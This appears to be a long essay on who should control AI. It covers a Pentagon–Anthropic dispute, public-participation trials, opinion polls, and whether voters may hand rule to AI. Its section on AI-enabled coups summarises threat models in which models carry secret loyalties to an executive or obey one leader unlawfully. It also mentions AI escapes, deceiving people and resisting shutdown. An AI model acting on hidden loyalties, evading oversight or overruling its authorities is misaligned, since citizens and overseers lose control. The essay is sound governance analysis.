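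But calling oversight an illusion goes too far. Lin had no expertise in AI, yet she made both sides produce evidence and established within months what Anthropic could and couldn't do to an installed model. Governments can also acquire some of the knowledge they lack. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and its experts can tell ministers what a model does without anyone understanding every number inside it. Medicines regulators can't explain how every drug works either, but they can demand trials and reject drugs that fail. For that they need the legal power to refuse approval and enough well-paid specialists to know when a trial is misleading.

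Governments can also capture companies, using their control over contracts and export licences to push them to serve the people in office. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't cooperate while agencies switched to other suppliers. A company that has seen this happen to a rival may decide not to set limits of its own.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including a democracy. Like Alexander, Davidson and colleagues worry that machines could replace the people who might refuse to take part. They identify three main dangers:

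- **AI that is loyal to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer could train a model to serve its chief executive while appearing to serve everyone else. If armies and ministries then adopted the model, he could use it against them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others noticed or caught up.

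The Pentagon's fear of hidden behaviour in a supplier's model is reasonable given the second danger. But the government wrongly treated it as a fear about Anthropic in particular. It had no evidence that Anthropic was planning sabotage, and OpenAI or Google could hide the same behaviour in their models. A government that took the danger seriously would test every supplier's models for secret loyalties and avoid relying on a single supplier.

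Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" also looks riskier in light of the first danger, because somebody has to decide what is lawful. If the president's appointees decide and the AI systems obey, a president can get an illegal order carried out by having a loyal lawyer approve it. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law rather than the person in charge, and they want rules that prevent any one official from controlling a large force of AI systems. But AI systems that judge the law for themselves might refuse a legitimate order in an emergency.

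Davidson and colleagues support their warning with an analysis of how a takeover could happen. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, which would need far more capable and widely deployed systems than most armies have now. But the main remedies have to come early, because a legislature that waits until a president already has an obedient machine army will be unable to take it away.

### Dividing authority

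If both companies and governments can abuse AI, it makes sense to give neither complete control. James Madison defended the American constitution in 1788 by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The aim is to avoid having to find a trustworthy ruler. For AI, a legislature could set the limits, a specialist agency could test models, courts could hear appeals, and companies could keep the right to openly refuse work. Several countries would need to share control of anything that could threaten them all.

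The Pentagon dispute is a small example of checks on power working. A judge could stop Trump and Hegseth from destroying Anthropic's business on their own, and the military could go to a rival if Anthropic tried to decide what it does. But courts can disagree, as the appeals court's ruling shows, and it may take years to learn which court was right.

Dividing authority slows decisions and can make it unclear who is responsible. After an accident, the company can blame the auditor, the auditor can blame the regulator, and the regulator can blame a legislature that never gave it enough staff. If five officials must approve a country's response to a cyberattack, the response may come too late. Rival countries may also refuse to wait, a reason governments and companies already give for not slowing down.

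Governments can limit these drawbacks by requiring different amounts of agreement for different decisions. A single regulator might be able to halt a dangerous training run for a few weeks, with a court reviewing the order afterwards. Using AI to watch the whole population, or putting armed machines under one command, might require prior consent from the legislature and a court. A wrongful pause costs money and delays useful products, but people can recover from it more easily than from a coup.

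The bodies that share authority over AI also need separate sources of information. If a company's board, its auditor, a ministry and a court all rely on the company's own account of what its model did, their four approvals may provide little more assurance than one would.

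## Trials of public participation in decisions about AI

Elections give the public some control over governments but very little over any particular AI system. Since 2023, companies and researchers have tried asking ordinary people for their views on AI, often about a thousand at a time. Most questions have been about how a chatbot should behave, and in the main trials the organisers were free to ignore the answers.

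### Rules for Claude written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. A survey company chose the participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Huang, Liao and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that they excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

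Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing a chatbot's principles can't give it a way to report anything.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement backed by 95 percent of the larger group but only 30 percent of the smaller one would have had more than 70 percent support overall but a score below 0.3. The researchers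 selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list at the time. They merged similar statements and reworded the list as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and an otherwise identical model on the company's own list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

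So the public's rules could replace a company's without making the model worse. The experiment is weaker evidence that the public chose good rules, because the two models were otherwise trained the same way and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles most participants chose would govern those who disagreed. The scoring method partly addresses this objection by giving a large dissenting group something close to a veto, but it doesn't protect a minority spread thinly across both groups. If 5 percent of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score about 0.9.

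Anthropic kept final control over the principles used to train Claude. It used the public's list to train a research model, but used only one of the list's clauses in training a Claude model that it released. Anthropic itself wrote the constitution it published in January 2026.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to experiment with democratic procedures for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

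Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that 85 percent of one winning team's participants supported a clause saying that a policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly" as new issues arise and AI develops. Few people would object to that, and it settles very little. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, though this doesn't show that they were right. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, notes that opinions often shifted, that participant selection was biased, and that opinions on polarising issues were hard to combine.

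Participants usually answered questions that others had chosen. In June 2023, however, 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online discussion in an assembly that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI, according to a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government.

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to bring public views into its work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's population. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices, all without reading the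 Spec. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the requests, and because the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have shifted its rankings towards what people like. The disagreements are more informative, and were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political messages tailored to particular audiences, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI allowed neither at that stage. It did clarify that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject.

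OpenAI refused tailored messages because of the risk of political targeting on a huge scale. The risk is serious, and participants who judged one conversation at a time had little reason to think about it. But OpenAI alone decided that it outweighed their preference, without asking them whether they would still want such messages after considering it. OpenAI also didn't check with participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant.

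A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how much disagreement an average can hide. The researchers released about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging replies to 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context. In a second study with 982 people, the criteria correctly predicted which of two replies a person would prefer only a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

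*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a separate collection of people's preferences about chatbots and calls the idea of a single aligned model an "illusion of consensus". Huang and colleagues had found little polarisation among their 1,002 American participants. Both findings are plausible, because people who agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful can still disagree about what it should tell a teenager who asks about abortion.

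OpenAI has continued this work. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described such public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. For now, though, people at OpenAI make the final decisions about the Spec.

### Letting people talk first

People clicking through a survey may never hear the other side. A mini-public of the kind Dahl proposed gives them time to.

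Meta used this approach in its Community Forums. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, chosen to represent their countries. They read briefing material, discussed it by video in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same questionnaire before and after. Majorities thought it acceptable for chatbots to use a user's past conversations and behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it. Meta treated the results as advice for its policies and products, so outsiders can't easily tell which decisions they affected, if any.

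In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Involving several companies makes it harder for one of them to shape the questions to suit its own product, but it doesn't stop them from leaving out questions that none of them wants to ask.

The Belgian government also ran a trial in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. It invited 60 residents drawn by lot to spend three weekends discussing AI and making recommendations to politicians, which ministers were free to disregard. Drawing lots prevents the organisers from picking people who agree with them, though those who accept the invitation may still be more interested in politics than those who refuse.

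A discussion among 60 people is expensive to run, and millions of people can't hold one. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions should come out of free and reasoned discussion. It works like this:

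1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose one.
4. The members criticise the chosen statement, the system revises it, and the members vote between versions.

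More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to one written by another participant acting as mediator 56 percent of the time. Groups were less divided after using the machine, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms. The researchers found similar effects in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

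The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine could replace a professional facilitator. The machine didn't check facts, so a group could use it to agree on something false. People may also have moved towards the machine's wording because it was persuasive, as AI can be, rather than because they understood each other better. No decision depended on the result, and the questions weren't about AI. The machine's best use may be to help many small groups draft proposals that people then vote on. If the vote is real, this would avoid the objections to treating an AI's reading of the public will as a decision.

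### How much power the participants had

These trials differ in who took part and how, but they are similar in how much power they gave participants. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for measuring this. It is modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from the person to the machine. Their Democracy Levels describe how much decision-making has passed from a company, agency or other authority that would otherwise decide alone:

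| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The authority decides alone. |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and what about. |
| L2 | Produces a specific decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a decision the authority can't veto, if it is feasible and within the agreed subject. |
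| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under agreed conditions, such as before the release of a new model. |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen, within a system of checks and balances. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from L0 to L1, because the public's list informed Anthropic's work but Anthropic decided what to do with it. If Anthropic had said beforehand how it would edit the list and on what grounds it could reject a principle, the exercise might have reached L2. A binding promise to adopt the result could have taken it to L3. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums at L1, since the forums were meant to be representative but only informed Meta's decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec exercise belongs at L1 for the same reason.

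Power and representativeness don't always go together. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on individual posts the company has removed or left up, regularly makes binding decisions, so it reaches L4 for those rulings. But it was not designed to represent the public. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have both a representative forum and a powerful board without giving the public any power.

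A higher level isn't always better. A company that promised to obey a badly run online poll would reach L3 and might do a lot of damage. Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether anyone could manipulate the process, and whether the authority can legally bind itself.

### Input without power, and power to refuse

Critics can reasonably call an L1 process market research. A soft-drink company may also ask a thousand people what they like, but that doesn't make its recipe democratic. OpenAI took the public's advice on tailored political messages where the company judged that advice suitable, which supports the critics' view. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

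Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations and the public both need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They also think a published scale makes it easier to catch a company claiming to be more democratic than it is. Their reply has some merit, since OpenAI published its participants' answers and outsiders can measure the gap between what people wanted and what the company did. But the need for practice is a good excuse only for a while, because a company still at L1 after ten years of trials would seem to have meant to stay there.

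A second complaint is that participants can help refine a product but can't reject it. The instructions for Collective Constitutional AI said that participants' rules would be used to train a chatbot, so people who thought Anthropic shouldn't build it had no useful way to say so. The residents' board that reviewed gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a more serious choice, because it could have recommended that the research remain halted. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on which decisions are open to the public as well as on how people express their preferences, and that the public should have a say in a system's objectives and infrastructure.

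People can refuse a chatbot by not using it, which is enough for most questions about tone and style. But that doesn't help someone who loses her job to an AI system she never chose, or whose country's elections are full of AI-written propaganda. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for democratic decisions is strongest where the effects fall on outsiders, people can't easily opt out, and enough is at stake to justify the cost. Their examples include how safe a model must be before release and whether AI agents may replace human workers. The companies' trials have mostly asked about the behaviour of chatbots, where people can opt out more easily.

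### Who should set an AI's values?

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make the deeper objection that the current ways of giving AI systems values aren't democratic at all. They discuss collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written constitution. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses the problem of putting values into a machine with the problem of choosing them. All three techniques can use values chosen by experts or by the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic used the same training method with two lists of principles from different sources.

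Steingrüber and Baum are right about the distinction, but Schuster and Kilov's complaint still applies to much of what companies do. When a company trains a model on ratings from paid workers, the workers' values influence the model even though nobody chose the workers as representatives. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) observes that such a model follows whichever preferences "annotation budgets happened to sample". *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes using a lottery with demographic quotas to replace or reweight these workers. It concedes that a panel matching the population by age or sex may still leave out important opinions, and that legitimacy requires more than representativeness.

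Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks wider participation is the wrong aim. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) he argues that many uses of AI don't need special democratic approval, that participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it takes time and money, which some people have much less of than others. Participants may also overlook the interests of people who don't take part. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic. This fits the evidence in the previous section, where a judge and a regulator could force a company to do things that no forum of users could.

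Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but don't think it is enough. Governments can be slow or undemocratic, AI crosses borders, and companies make many important decisions long before a law is passed. The two positions are compatible in practice if public forums supplement regulators. They conflict when a company offers a forum as a reason not to be regulated. Himmelreich's worry about duplication is then more serious than he makes it sound, because the weaker forum could displace the stronger regulator.

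Majorities have often supported discrimination, so leaving decisions to experts might seem simpler. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* stresses that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. Steingrüber and Baum examine whether democratic methods have some other advantage, focusing on coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. Nobody has coerced its owner if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, the designers have imposed their values on her and owe her a justification.

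Advocates of democratic control say that a fair vote supplies a standard that people cannot reasonably reject. But someone has to choose the voting rules first, and people may reasonably reject those too. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on something too general to guide a machine, as the 85 percent clause shows.

Experts can offer a different justification that accounts for moral uncertainty. They could give each moral view a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an option is under that view, and add up the results. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that tailored political messages are mildly useful (+10) and a 30 percent chance that they seriously wrong voters (−40). The total is 7 − 12 = −5, so the chatbot shouldn't write the messages. But people who disagree about the messages will also disagree about the probabilities and scores, and the calculation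 doesn't determine who should choose those numbers.

Because neither approach may be enough on its own, Steingrüber and Baum would combine the two and make sure people can choose among several differently aligned AI systems. That choice protects users well but does less for a voter who receives a manipulative message from someone else's chatbot, so some rules would still have to apply to everyone.

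### Competence, and decisions that bind a country

The trials count against the crudest version of the argument from flawed judgment. Ordinary people gave reasons, wrote usable rules and discussed unfamiliar questions coherently. But the organisers helped them a lot. In Huang and colleagues' early pilots, participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed off-topic rules. The final sample also left out the people who knew least about AI, though any national vote would include them.

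The survey trials also left out much of what makes government difficult. Huang and colleagues didn't ask people what a chatbot should do when two principles, such as helpfulness and caution, conflict. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. Deliberative forums come closer to testing how well people weigh competing aims. But even in these forums, nobody could mark most of the answers right or wrong, so the trials can't show that citizens judge better than experts or companies do.

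Sample size is a smaller problem than it looks, because a truly random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of a whole country's opinion. However, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have only about ten members in the sample, too few to show much about what that group wants. People outside the sample also get no chance to give their opinion, even if the sample accurately predicts what the country would say.

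Giving a panel real power would also change how people outside it behaved. Companies had little reason to lobby the 1,002 participants because they could ignore the list those participants produced. If a panel could block the release of a model worth billions of dollars, companies and campaigners would try to influence its members and the experts who briefed them, and the losing side would question how the organisers had chosen the panel. None of the trials tested whether participants could withstand this pressure.

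Experience with other subjects suggests that a link to a binding decision matters a great deal. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to represent the population, recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year, and 66 percent voted to remove it. In France, 150 citizens drawn by lot did serious work on climate proposals but depended on President Macron's promise to pass them on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and parliament later weakened others.

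The Irish approach would let a small group study AI carefully while the whole electorate made the final decision. In Ireland, about a year and a half passed between the assembly's first meeting and the referendum, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The approach would therefore suit lasting questions, such as whether the police may use AI to watch everyone in public, much better than a decision about whether to release a particular model next month.

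## What surveys say people want

About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The wording doesn't specify which humans, so someone could agree with it and want Congress, a panel of scientists or Anthropic's founders in charge.

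### Whom people trust with AI

Anthropic (2026), the largest American survey on this, was commissioned by one of the companies people were judging. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Independent experts were by far the most popular choice, and AI companies were the least popular. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a similar result from 2,000 adults that autumn. In its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the most popular answers to "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" were scientific organisations and national regulators, while companies came fourth.

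Other polls are much more favorable to the companies. Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025 and found more trust in technology companies than in the federal government. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 1,001 registered voters, surveyed in December 2025, chose the industry slightly more often than any other overseer. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that another 1,002 voters rated each body separately in May 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* covers the question closest to final authority: who should prevail when the government and the companies disagree over safety.

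| Poll | What it asked | Companies | Federal government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 50% | 35% | Not reported |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? (one answer) | 28% | Congress 24%, president 11% | Not offered |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have "a great deal of responsibility"? | 54% | 51% | Not reported |
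| Verasight | Who should have the final say over safety? | 16% | 49% | Not offered |

Most of these differences probably come from how the questions were asked. The December poll didn't offer scientists as an option, so voters who would have picked them had to pick somebody else. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, because someone can think a factory is responsible for cleaning up its own river without trusting the factory. When a question asks whether the government or the companies should win a dispute, far more people choose the government, although 35 percent of Verasight's respondents weren't sure.

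People want the government to have power over AI even though they expect it to use that power badly. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found in June that only 9 percent had high confidence in Congress in general, compared with 20 percent for large technology companies.

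People can consistently want strict regulation of AI while lacking confidence in the government's regulation of it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked that confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so some of this distrust is probably of the people in office, whom voters can replace. Support for strict regulation depends much less on party. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted it.

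Brennan would want to know what better-informed people think. The Future of Life Institute tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. The highest scorers preferred scientific bodies as decision-makers, while the lowest scorers preferred the companies. If people had to pass this quiz to vote, the electorate would therefore be more in favour of regulation. But two of the abilities in the quiz were deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down, so people who worry about AI had an advantage. People who work in AI, who presumably know something about it, were the most likely of any group to support unrestricted development, at 52 percent. An organisation with different aims could write an equally accurate quiz that favoured people who work in AI.

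### Whether to build it, or only how to use it

Many Americans object to building superintelligence, not just to particular uses of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in September 2023, described in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, had already found that 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

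In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Both results can be right, because the bill's pause was temporary and someone may want to keep today's chatbots but still oppose superintelligence.

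People's wish for a slower pace is harder to reconcile with their views on competition. Most people in the CBS survey thought America had to develop AI faster than China. That same week, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three percent thought safe and responsible development mattered more, and only 23 percent chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents in both polls did not have to say what they would do if slowing down meant losing the race.

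Smaller changes in wording usually matter less. In an older survey, Rethink Priorities described a pause on AI research in fairly neutral terms and estimated support at 51 percent, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version.

The escapes of summer 2026 seem to have changed public opinion little. In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in an Associated Press poll published in October, 64 percent thought its development was too fast. The comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, but it suggests that most of the public's unease predated the summer's news.

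These polls don't establish that people want to make the decision themselves. Most of the questions are about what the government should do, and when the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide "whether" as well as "how", scientists and regulators came first. Most Americans seem to want somebody other than the companies to be able to say no, but there is much less evidence that they want a referendum.

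Low expectations may be part of the reason, since people who have never had influence over a decision may not think to ask for it. Two thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, whatever they thought of the idea. In an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 48.7 percent said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything.

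### AI systems in place of politicians

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey preferred AI to politicians for making policy. Two years later, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, and about half of the Europeans were in favour. The question offered only a choice between an algorithm and politicians, whom many respondents disliked, but reporters often cited the result as evidence that people were ready for government by machine.

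The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of surveys covering dozens of countries, give people more options. Three of the results look contradictory:

- 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to a report quoted in CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026).
- About 37 percent agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.
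- 3.7 percent would most like an AI to decide community matters for them.

(Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the project's year, gives 58 percent for the second item as well, which looks like a mix-up with the first.)

People who don't trust politicians can trust a chatbot more without trusting it much, and believing that a machine could decide better doesn't mean wanting it to. The last figure comes from the ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries. Only 8.4 percent of them wanted another human to decide for them, while 49.7 percent wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many agreed that people should decide because they are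 the ones affected, which is a moral objection to the argument from flawed judgment that greater accuracy wouldn't answer.

These participants don't represent the world. The project recruits them online, and two thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. Such a group might be unusually comfortable with AI, which makes its reluctance to hand over decisions striking. In an earlier round, though, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 28 percent wanted an AI system to set aside existing rules, or overrule the authorities, when it worked out that the result would be better.

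Americans seem at least as cautious. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority, and between 45 and 54 percent didn't want AI used in those decisions at all. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens that spring how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 5 percent answered "a great deal" and 36 percent "not at all".

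Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3 percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14 percent wanted a human alone and 81 percent wanted both. In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, a person advised by a better machine often did worse than the machine by itself, so most of the poll's respondents may have chosen a less accurate diagnosis. They may have believed that two opinions are always safer than one, not fully accepted the premise, or wanted a doctor who would have to answer for a mistake. The poll doesn't show which of these motives they had, and only the last would still be a reason to involve a doctor if there were good evidence that the machine does better alone.

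### Government that people don't have to watch

People can want to keep control without wanting to exercise it often. *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, argued that many Americans would rather not take a larger part in politics. Such people assume that nearly everyone shares the same basic goals, so they see debate as a waste of time and compromise as selling out. They would be happy for competent people with nothing to gain to make most decisions out of sight. The title refers to stealth aircraft, because these Americans want democracy to be available when something goes wrong but otherwise don't want to see it. In Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's 1998 survey, 31 percent agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts, and 32 percent said the same of successful business people.

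Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani studied a related outlook in nine European democracies in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022). They measured technocratic attitudes with three groups of statements, about the value of expertise, whether leaders should be more capable than ordinary people, and hostility to politicians and parties. Some citizens held all three views. Bertsou and Caramani distinguished these citizens from populists, who are also hostile to politicians, because they would replace politicians with people who know more rather than with people who carry out the popular will.

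A chatbot appeals to both halves of the stealth ideal because it seems knowledgeable and has no career to advance. But the company that owns it does have something to gain. According to Agnew, the project's research director, 36.9 percent of Global Dialogues participants distrust the companies, while 15.5 percent distrust the chatbots. Someone who hands decisions to a chatbot because it has no interests of its own may therefore be handing them to a company she distrusts.

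Later research found that support for stealth democracy depends partly on the alternatives. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), Michael Neblo and colleagues added survey statements expressing the opposite view, including one that the people and their elected representatives should have the final say instead of unelected experts. Large majorities agreed with these too. The study also found that people fed up with ordinary party politics were often the most willing to join a serious discussion, so they might welcome a place in a mini-public.

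### Whether a majority could vote away its final authority

If opinion changed and 70 percent of a country wanted an AI system to govern it, politicians would have good reason to take the idea seriously, but the system still wouldn't have a right to rule. Polls aren't binding, and people answer them without hearing the other side or living with the result. The system's rule would also fail Estlund's test if the remaining 30 percent had reasonable doubts about it. The same goes for rule by a council of experts, however popular.

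A properly run referendum would be a much stronger basis for handing over power than a survey. Democracies do vote to limit their own power, as when they adopt constitutions that are difficult to amend or join treaties such as the one that protects the European Central Bank's independence. A supporter of handover can argue that a people free to bind itself in these ways should also be free to choose a better ruler, and that a philosopher who forbids this is himself acting as a guardian. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people could authorise a sovereign and have no right to take the authority back, because the alternative was civil war.

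The usual reply is that giving up the power to choose isn't an ordinary use of that power. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't sell himself into slavery in the name of freedom, because he would be using his freedom once to lose it for good. Jean-Jacques Rousseau added in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. Rousseau's point is stronger for countries than for individuals. If a country with a voting age of 18 held a referendum on permanent rule by AI, then fifty years later nobody under 68 would have been old enough to vote in it. The older voters could decide for themselves, but it is hard to see what entitled them to decide permanently for everyone else.

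France came close to this by ordinary political means. After Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in December 1851, official results showed that more than 90 percent of voters approved, and a second vote a year later made him emperor. The police had arrested many of his opponents, so the votes were not fair. But even fair votes would have left the French with the same problem once they changed their minds. Bonaparte ruled until defeat in a war removed him from power in 1870.

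Popper recognised that a majority might vote for a tyrant, but he thought this refuted only the idea that democracy means doing whatever the majority wants. If democracy means being able to remove rulers without bloodshed, a vote to end that ability is a vote against democracy, even if the count is honest. It doesn't follow that some wiser body should have the power to stop the vote, which would bring guardianship back. One can instead hold that the vote authorises the new ruler only while people still want it, and that later citizens may reverse it whatever the text says.

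The practical terms therefore matter more than the size of the majority. Voters who let an AI system govern for five years and kept the means to refuse it a second term would be delegating power, perhaps unwisely, but with no end date they would be giving up final authority. A ban on superintelligence does not give up that authority, even if its supporters call it permanent, because a later legislature can repeal it.
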